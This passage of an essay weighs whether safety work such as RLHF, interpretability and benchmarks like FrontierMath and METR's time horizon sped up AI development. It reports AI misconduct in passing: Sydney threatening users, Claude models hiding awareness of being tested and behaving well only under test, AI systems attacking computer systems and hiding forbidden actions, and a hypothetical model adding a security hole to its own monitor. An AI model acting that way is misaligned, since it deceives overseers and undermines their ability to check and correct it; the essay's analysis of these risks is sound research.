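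Its successor, text-davinci-003, used full RLHF and came out two days before ChatGPT. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, compared the two on language tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions about a passage. The RLHF model did about as well as the older one on most tasks and worse on two. They concluded that RLHF makes answers more like a person's without directly improving performance. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* that people preferred the new model's answers but that it was not fundamentally more capable.

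These results support Christiano on what the model could do, but a test by Scale suggests that they support him less on what people would pay for. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared how accurately the two models classified 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model was right 91.6 percent of the time and the RLHF model 87.2 percent. Without examples, the RLHF model was over 30 percent more accurate than the older one. Members of the public rarely put worked examples in their questions, so RLHF helped most in the situation ChatGPT's users would be in. Scale had an interest in this result, since it supplied the human feedback to OpenAI. The two models may also have differed in their other training data.

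A second piece of evidence was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He later added that this had been confirmed. Habryka thought Sydney showed that the next best method after RLHF did not produce a commercially viable product, even with a stronger underlying model.

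Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. For example, Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 did not. Sydney also read web pages during conversations, and some users planted text online to provoke it. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft partly blamed very long conversations, which it said could confuse the model. With so many differences, we can't tell from Sydney how much RLHF was worth, but the case does show that a rich company with a very capable model could fail to make a well-behaved chatbot by supervised training, at least in a hurry. This counts somewhat against Christiano's view that supervised training was a readily available substitute.

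The importance of the chat format is equally hard to isolate. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT was fundamentally the same technology as the models the company already sold to developers, perhaps with a small difference due to RLHF, but that the public reaction was totally different. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. However, the models developers could use for most of 2022 had only supervised training. The chat format, free access and full RLHF reached the public within the same week, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which of them mattered most. Leike said that OpenAI didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

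The evidence suggests that Christiano underestimated how much RLHF added to the product and that Habryka underestimated the role of the format and free access. If RLHF accounts for half of a 1–4 week speed-up, it contributed between half a week and two weeks, not counting any effect of other companies adopting it later.

### If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4

The effect of the release depends on what would have happened without it. Brockman said in a 2026 Stratechery interview (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*) that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022 and that OpenAI planned to launch it in March 2023. The company was sure that GPT-4 would change the world. It released ChatGPT first partly to test its systems under real use, and did not expect people to love the weaker model. Murati gave another reason, which was that OpenAI wanted feedback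 from researchers to help make GPT-4 safer and more reliable.

Even without ChatGPT, the public would probably have seen a more impressive model, GPT-4, about 15 weeks later. Suppose GPT-4 would have started the same boom, and that the boom made AI progress s times as fast as before. Delaying the boom by 15 weeks would delay every later milestone by 15 × (1 − 1/s) weeks. If the boom made progress 20 percent faster, the delay would be two and a half weeks, which is within Christiano's range. For the delay to reach eight weeks, the low end of Habryka's range, the boom would have had to more than double the speed of progress.

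GPT-4 might have caused a smaller boom, though. OpenAI charged for access to it at first, and without ChatGPT it might have seemed like one more product for developers. In that case, ChatGPT's effect could have lasted well beyond March. But seeing the new model in the summer of 2022 had prompted Microsoft to explore putting a chatbot into Bing, so the race with Google did not depend entirely on ChatGPT. OpenAI also spent months training GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing it, so a world without ChatGPT's release is quite different from a world without RLHF, in which GPT-4 might have behaved more like Sydney.

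ChatGPT may have slowed development in some ways. Asked by Stratechery whether ChatGPT's success with consumers had distracted OpenAI and used up its chips, Brockman granted that there was some truth in the view that the company had been late to AI agents. He also expected ChatGPT's billion users to benefit the company later. The release also alarmed people. One participant in the 2023 argument expected regulation to slow AI down, driven by public concern and large companies' preference for rules that burden smaller rivals. Habryka expected the reverse, because Microsoft and Google would now have more reason to resist regulation. Christiano saw some value in alerting the public earlier, and argued that holding back RLHF would only have led to faster progress later.

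### Reinforcement learning since 2023

Developers later adopted preference training widely, and other researchers soon found simpler versions. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several that need no separate reward model, including one that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. This suggests that many people could do such work once they saw a reason to, which supports Christiano's view that RLHF was replaceable. But Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula for preferences as the 2017 paper, and they worked after ChatGPT had shown how useful the method was. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how soon anyone would have started without OpenAI's example.

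Since late 2024, leading developers have also relied on reinforcement learning in which a computer checks the model's answers. The model tries to solve a mathematics problem with a known answer, or to write code that passes a set of tests, and learns from its successes. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early models trained this way, and the method accounts for much of the progress in mathematics, programming and agents that models made in 2025 and 2026. Neither Christiano nor Habryka included this kind of training in his estimate.

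RLHF probably helped this development somewhat, because the OpenAI team had to build a good deal of software to run reinforcement learning on language models and learned how to do it. But when a computer can check the answer, there is no need to learn the reward from human judgements. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that reinforcement learning had already succeeded on tasks with a clear reward, and that RLHF was meant for the others. The newer training therefore owes more to that older work than its name might suggest. However, if the shared software and experience brought the newer training forward by even a month, Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own contribution may be too low.

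Investment has since grown far beyond what either man was discussing, as Anthropic's compute commitments show. If ChatGPT caused even a small part of this growth, the $10 billion estimate was far too low. But if language models would have attracted the money anyway once they became good enough, ChatGPT mostly changed when the growth began. The size of the boom can't be used to tell which is true, because it would be large either way.

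### How far the case applies to other safety research

RLHF sped up AI development more than most safety research is likely to. It made models do what users asked, which is also what customers pay for. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. When users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. The method also worked on many kinds of tasks and cost little compared with training a new model.

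People also discuss RLHF because it became famous. Using it to estimate the average effect of safety projects would be like using Google to estimate the average return on start-ups, since the average must include the many projects that no company ever used. But for someone choosing a project, the average may matter less than the chance of another RLHF, because one such case could outweigh hundreds of projects with no effect.

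The argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway is a weaker excuse for the speed-up than it may seem. One critic told Christiano that, if it were true, his work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that doing something earlier, and in a different way, matters a great deal in science. That is a fair reply, but it applies to the harms as well. If RLHF arrived two years early, that gave safety researchers two more years to study its failures and companies two more years to sell products that used it. The benefit can still be larger than the harm, as Christiano believes, but a comparison has to count the extra time toward both.

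Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that before ChatGPT, Christiano doubted that a lack of RLHF was limiting sales. The reasoning was that companies interested in capabilities would otherwise have been working on RLHF. ChatGPT is a strong counterexample to this argument, whoever made it. The companies had overlooked something valuable, so their lack of interest in a safety technique is poor evidence that the technique will not speed up their progress.

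## Interpretability research as a source of better models and products

Companies had an obvious use for RLHF because it changes how a model behaves. Interpretability research has a less direct link to faster development because it explains what a model is already doing. Understanding how today's models work might suggest a better basic network design or a better way to train one. Interpretability tools might help engineers find and fix a model's faults. Explanations might also persuade customers or regulators who won't accept a system that nobody understands.

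In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. They ask whether this understanding makes AI safer, and list the risks as false confidence, failures in use, malicious exploitation and resources diverted from other work. They don't give faster AI progress its own heading, although people in AI safety have argued about it for years.

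### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The best-documented case began with a discovery about attention, the mechanism that lets a language model look back over a text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its attention heads picks out earlier tokens that might help predict the next one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied what they called induction heads, which continue a pattern. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. For example, if a story begins "The cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next.

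This rule can work even on sequences unlike anything in the training data, because it depends on the text at hand. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Later evidence supports them, at least for small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads of three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The two smaller models' performance fell to chance, and the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

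Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text so far, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language than models that use attention. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used research on induction heads to find out why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it was given several pairs, such as letters with numbers, and had to supply the number that went with a given letter.

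| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state-space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens.

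Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens from different parts of a text. They designed H3 to do both. One part of an H3 layer keeps a short record of the latest tokens, and another can hold a token for the rest of the sequence. The layer makes comparisons by multiplying the outputs of these parts by other signals computed from the input. A hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, which beat the Transformer, the standard attention-based design. The team built hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which again had lower perplexity than Transformers and could generate text 2.4 times as fast.

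Several of the same people then worked on Hyena, which generalised H3 and used no attention. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made the tests harder by adding more symbols and much longer sequences. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97 percent of answers right on the recall test, and no other design that could run at that length got above 3 percent. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters almost matched a Transformer of the same size (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) and took nearly 20 percent less computation to train. Hyena was 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention on inputs of 64,000 tokens, though slower on short ones.

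Interpretability research clearly contributed to capabilities research here, and Fu and colleagues gave it credit. But it contributed only part of H3's design. State-space models came from elsewhere, and Fu and colleagues credit a separate source for associative recall. Much of H3's speed came from FlashConv, a program unrelated to induction heads that they wrote to make better use of graphics chips.

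Interpretability research supplied a diagnosis and a way to test designs with little compute. Poli and colleagues found that designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tests as on a large collection of real text. A researcher could therefore reject a bad design after training a two-layer model instead of a large one. This testing method may have been more useful than either architecture, since anyone could reuse it on later designs.

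### Whether frontier models use these designs

H3 influenced later research. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention in language, and calls FlashConv a direct ancestor of later programs of its kind. This line of research continued with Mamba, a 2023 design by Dao and Albert Gu that can retain information selectively, depending on its input. Nvidia and IBM have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

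None of those models is at the frontier, and there is no public evidence that a frontier model uses H3 or Hyena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full architectures of their leading models, so one of them may have used ideas from H3 or Hyena without saying so. Attention also became faster and more efficient in these years, so replacing it would have saved less.

Suppose a frontier company had cut the compute needed for all its capability research by 20 percent without losing anything. That would be like having 25 percent more compute, and as a rough estimate from Gan's formula, Gan's 18-month scenario would end about six weeks sooner. Hyena's actual effect on the frontier was almost certainly much smaller. Poli and colleagues tested language models with well under a billion parameters, and Hyena's saving came only from attention's comparisons between tokens, whose share of the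 work varies with model size and text length. Still, six weeks is more than Christiano's highest estimate for the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that an architecture that did work at scale could matter a lot.

### Finding and repairing faults

When a model misbehaves, its outputs seldom reveal whether the cause was bad data, a badly chosen reward or something in the prompt. Interpretability could narrow the search. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), an early example from Anthropic researchers, found that repeating a small part of the training data many times can make a model much worse, and connected this with damage to the model's induction heads. At the time, the researchers knew of only one other study that linked mechanisms inside a network to its overall training performance, the original work on induction heads. The practical lesson was to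 remove duplicates from training data. An engineer could have learned that from the performance figures alone, so the interpretability work did more to improve understanding than to speed up development.

Interpretability played a larger part in a 2026 case. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability, studied preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. It used data and software from Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its training materials in full. According to Ai2, Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. Without such a method, a developer might have to discard a useful dataset or accept the fault. The fixes did not create new gains, but a frontier company that could repair its training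 data this precisely would probably waste fewer training runs.

Anthropic has used interpretability on its own frontier models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that puts a model's internal state into words. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record an activation, which is a list of numbers that represents what the model is computing at some moment.
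2. One copy of the model writes a short description of the activation.
3. Another copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone.
4. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt numbers more accurate, so the description has to carry real information about the activation.

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate trial, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned did better when they could use the method. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, judged that the method already deserves a place in such audits as a source of hypotheses for other methods to confirm.

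The same tool could presumably help someone find out why a model fails at mathematics. Anthropic released the training code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so researchers elsewhere can try. But the published case studies focus on safety, and none reports a gain in general ability.

### A shift towards practical problems

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to work mainly towards a full account of how neural networks function, but it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Part of the reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing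 out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to explain why.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where they could measure whether their methods helped. The team had previously published disappointing results from applying sparse autoencoders, then one of the field's most popular tools, to practical tasks.

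This shift probably makes interpretability less likely to inspire another Hyena, because the work on induction heads came out of the older, more theoretical programme. But it also brings the field closer to everyday engineering. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and the team wants to understand how training shapes what a model does in new situations. Poor generalisation is a safety problem, since a model that behaves well only in familiar settings is dangerous, but it is also a problem for anyone trying to teach a model to program or do research. A company that could predict what a model would learn from a dataset could train a more capable model with the same compute, so this part of the new agenda seems to carry the largest risk of speeding up AI development.

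### Selling explanations

In a 2025 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that businesses keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He added that the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions, which current models can't provide. He also said that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. If it succeeds, the new sales would speed up development just as sales from any other gain in dependability would.

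It is hard to say how large those sales might be. Amodei identified uses that were closed to AI, but he did not show that interpretability would open them. A bank that has to explain why it refused someone a loan needs the actual reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training process does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model is doing. A regulator might reasonably refuse to rely on a description that is merely plausible. Banks could also use simpler models that people already understand, or test an opaque one more heavily.

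The clearest commercial demand so far has come from AI companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, and its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with the start-up Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* said Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire.

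The price shows that OpenAI thought interpretability might be very valuable, but not what for. The company might have wanted to prevent another breach, reassure customers, improve its training, or keep a useful supplier away from a rival. It has at least found a use for Goodfire in safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the start-up as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but complained that they would get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

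### Findings that could delay a release

Interpretability can slow development if it reveals a fault that a company then has to repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this might happen. Neel Nanda recounts in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model seemed never to misbehave in Anthropic's misalignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that went with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often, so the good results had been partly misleading.

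Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, and it released Opus 4.6 after finding unspoken awareness of testing in that model too. No developer appears to have said publicly that an interpretability finding delayed a model. Short delays would be easy to miss, since companies change release dates for many reasons and seldom explain them. Repairing a fault found during training might also take a week but prevent a longer interruption later, in which case the finding would speed the company up.

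By explaining why a model misbehaved, interpretability research could speed up releases by cautious developers and slow down releases by careless ones. Suppose a model adds a security hole to the software that monitors it. The model may be working against its developers, which would call for a thorough investigation and perhaps new training, or it may have misunderstood the task, which might need only a small correction. A cautious company would hold the model back until it knew which, so evidence of an innocent mistake would let it release sooner. A careless company would release the model without finding out, and only strong evidence of bad intent might stop it. Both effects depend on the explanation being right, and Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or incorrect one can create false confidence.

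Interpretability also uses compute and skilled staff. Anthropic's method for describing activations requires further reinforcement learning on two extra copies of the model, and the people who run it could work on capabilities instead. Like other safety research, interpretability slows frontier progress by taking these resources from capability research, though only slightly as long as interpretability teams use little of a company's compute.

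### What later evidence says about the disagreement

Dan Hendrycks, whose textbook tells safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect of their work, could not name a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability. Those who shared his view concluded that the field had improved safety with almost no effect on capabilities. Others argued that any good tool for explaining a model also helps debug it, and that engineers in fields such as computer graphics make much faster progress when they can see what their programs are doing. When asked for a major advance that depended on interpretability research, people usually cited the Hyena architecture.

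Hyena shows that interpretability has contributed to capabilities research, but it doesn't meet Hendrycks's challenge because it never became a leading model. An older case, published in 2014, comes closer. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what each layer of AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition network, had learned to detect. The pictures revealed flaws in the early layers, and the network they redesigned in response beat AlexNet on the standard test of the time. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, and a person could learn a good deal by looking at their filters one at a time. Researchers have found it much harder to learn how to improve a large language model's design by studying its internals.

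Proponents of the debugging argument were partly right. Anthropic's audits and Goodfire's work with Ai2 show that developers use interpretability to find faults. But AI advanced enormously between 2023 and 2026 while, as Barez and colleagues describe, understanding of its internal workings lagged behind. Developers evidently did not need to understand their models to improve them quickly. This suggests that interpretability has not greatly sped up AI development so far, although better tools could change that.

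Nanda took a position between the two when discussing his own work on grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. One critic thought that insights into grokking might eventually help people train models faster. Nanda replied that the work was far removed from frontier models and that any effect on capabilities would probably be indirect, such as by advancing the general science of deep learning or drawing more people into interpretability. He expected the safety benefits to outweigh any such effect.

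His prediction is the hardest to test, because a diffuse effect leaves little evidence. H3 is an exception only because its designers recorded where their tests came from. They worked at universities, published everything, and picked up the idea within months of the research on induction heads. A frontier company that used interpretability research in the same way today would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence for Hendrycks's view now than it was when he first stated it.

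## How evaluations and benchmarks speed up or delay development

A company can build a good model without understanding its inner workings, but it has to test the model, because engineers who try a new training method need to measure whether it helped. Many of their tests come from outside groups that meant to inform the public or warn of danger. One example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) from Epoch AI that OpenAI paid for. In under two years, AI models went from failing almost all of FrontierMath to solving almost all of its hardest part.

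### How OpenAI came to own the problems

By 2024 the leading models did so well on standard mathematics tests that their scores hardly differed. Epoch AI had more than 60 mathematicians write harder problems, and kept most of the problems private so that models couldn't learn the answers from the internet. When it announced the resulting benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

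Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of the deal with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It also has the solutions to all but 50, and Epoch AI withholds those solutions so that it can test models independently. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

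Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, so the first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention the company. It got permission shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Epoch AI then added an acknowledgement to the paper, but did not explain who could see the problems until January 2025, after people had noticed the acknowledgement and asked about it. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admits that his organisation should have pushed harder to be open with them. He also says that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

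Critics worried that a company holding the problems could do more than train on them. It can also test many small experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, which is far more useful than one score for a finished model. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build an early warning of dangerous AI, and would have refused to help OpenAI in this way.

However, OpenAI could probably have got a similar test elsewhere. One outside estimate put the cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million, which is very little for a frontier company, and mathematicians will work for other employers. Owning these problems therefore gave OpenAI at most a few months' earlier use of one test among many.

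### From 5 percent to 97.6 percent

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, often by spending weeks on a piece of research and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that the problems could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

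| Model | Developer | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | – | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | 97.6% | Revised |

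Part of the rise came from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 models began to run out of tokens before they could finish, so Epoch AI allowed them ten times as many. OpenAI later found more errors in the problems than it had expected, and Epoch AI audited them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If no model could have given the expected answer to any of those 19, the highest possible score before the revision was about 62 percent. The jump from 38 to 83 percent therefore probably exaggerates how much models improved. But the later scores show that AI can now solve nearly all of these problems.

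OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't seem to explain its models' success. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it didn't. The difference is not statistically significant, but a model that had memorised answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them from the held-back set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also scored 90 percent, although Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's problems.

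These comparisons can't show whether FrontierMath sped up AI development. If OpenAI used FrontierMath problems to choose better training methods, the resulting models would do better on the held-back problems too. The rising scores can't show it either, because models might have improved just as quickly without the test.

The effect was probably small. In 2025, a small experimental model would have failed nearly every Tier 4 problem whether or not engineers had improved it, so Tier 4 scores could hardly have guided their experiments. The easier tiers were more useful for that, but companies had many other mathematics problems to use. In Gan's scenario, one percent more compute for all of a leading company's capability research would save only about two days, and a single mathematics test is unlikely to have helped that much.

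A solved test also creates demand for a harder one. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Some tests measure skills that are more directly useful for AI development. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures how well a model chooses experiments in AI research while a fixed coding agent runs them. On its eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempts by 24 human experts. A company that used TasteVal to improve its models' research judgement could speed up its own work, whereas improving scores on FrontierMath helps only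 if the mathematical skill carries over to AI research. But frontier companies can learn from thousands of their own experiments, so they would probably work on this skill without TasteVal.

### Test problems as training material

A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, tools for attempting them and automatic scoring. FrontierMath has all three. The model reads a problem, runs Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer. The answer earns one point if correct and none otherwise. A developer could use the same software to train a model by rewarding it for each correct answer.

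FrontierMath has only 338 problems, too few for training on them to speed up AI development much. A model also can't learn much from a problem it never solves, because it has no successful attempt to imitate. If a developer did train on the problems, it could no longer use the benchmark to measure how well its model solves new ones. OpenAI therefore had a reason to keep its verbal promise not to train on them, although outsiders can't check whether it did.

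METR keeps many of its tasks private, and when it tests a model with public weights, it uses only hosting companies that store none of the data. These precautions make direct reuse of the tasks less likely, but a developer can still see what kind of task the test contains and commission thousands like it. People who write tests also learn skills they can sell, as the founders of Mechanize did at Epoch AI.

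Developers would have wanted most of this training material anyway. METR tests mainly software engineering, and its president, Chris Painter, said on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots that this was partly because the industry was already focused on it (*Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In that case, the companies' interest led to the test. A test is more likely to speed up training if it makes a neglected skill easy to score for the first time.

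### Elicitation and METR's time horizon

Elicitation is prompting, tooling or training that brings out abilities a model already has but does not readily show. Evaluators need it because a model with dangerous abilities may fail a test for them if its instructions are poor. But a method that makes the model succeed also makes it more useful.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends on elicitation. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to complete its tasks and records their times, then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The probability of success has roughly this form:

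P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human's time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try out the model on a small set of tasks separate from the main test. They choose a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step, and fix problems that would make the model fail for uninteresting reasons. For the main test, they run the model six times on each task and look for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

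If METR invented and published a much better scaffold, any developer could copy it. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, was wary of this in 2023 and left the design of its agents out of a report on GPT-4 and Claude. By 2026 the scaffolds METR chose from included Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. An evaluator that uses the companies' own products is unlikely to be much better than they are at getting the best out of their models.

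Running a model repeatedly can also reveal abilities that a single run misses. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, one run solved a problem that no model had solved before. A developer that learns this may spend more computing on each hard question, but it can learn the same thing just as easily by running its own model several times, so outside elicitation probably saves it little time. Outside elicitation may help smaller companies and hobbyists more, but they don't usually build frontier models.

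### What buyers and investors do with the scores

Companies use high scores to sell their models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's scores on three benchmarks near the beginning: 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A high score on a hacking test is a warning, but it's also a reason to buy for a company that wants to find holes in its own software.

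Some of these sales just move money from one frontier company to another. Benchmarks speed up the frontier through sales only if they lead customers to spend more on AI in total, or to leave companies that are far behind. Without independent tests, OpenAI would still have published some evidence that its model was good, though buyers might have trusted it less.

METR's chart of time horizons has reached a wider audience. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers and businesspeople repost it constantly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said it introduced many people to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Tracy Alloway, co-host of the podcast Odd Lots, said in April 2026 that investors were basing many decisions on METR's charts. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, roughly double the previous record.

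Weisenthal admitted he had first taken this to mean the model could work alone for 12 hours. The chart shows the difficulty of tasks the model can complete half the time, and METR estimates that an AI agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. An investor who misses these points may expect AI to replace staff sooner than it can, and so invest more than the evidence justifies. METR publishes the chart's limits beside it, including a warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

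A presenter's remark about investors is suggestive evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't show how much they would have invested without METR's chart. In the same conversation, Weisenthal mentioned Anthropic's revenue as another line going almost straight up. Someone with access to that figure has a good reason to invest whether or not METR exists. METR's chart probably mattered more in 2025, when AI revenue was much smaller.

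Painter said METR made the chart to learn when AI systems could act independently enough to escape human control. He said METR doesn't engage much with the investment side and wants to let people do what they like with the information. That is a reasonable policy for a research group, but it leaves METR with little idea of how much its work affects investment.

### Christiano's argument for sharing results

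Paul Christiano, who co-founded METR, argued for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when the group was still ARC Evals and part of his research centre. He accepted that publishing evaluations would speed up AI somewhat, because people who had underestimated the models might invest more, and researchers who understood the models' weaknesses might fix them sooner. But he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

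Christiano thought the main benefit was that developers and governments take better precautions when they know what AI can do. A company that underestimates its model may protect it too weakly against theft, or assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. He also expected evaluations to teach outsiders more than the people who build models, who already have a good sense of what their models can do.

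Another reason he gave was that few people were working on AI agents in 2023, so he expected early improvements to use up easy gains that later investment would otherwise have found. If better agents brought AI progress forward by a day, he guessed that slower progress later would offset about half a day, though he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also thought a day would be worth about twice as much to safety researchers once AI was very powerful, because they could study the systems they were worried about.

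If g is the part of the day that comes back and v is how much more a later day is worth, the net benefit, in days at their 2023 value, is

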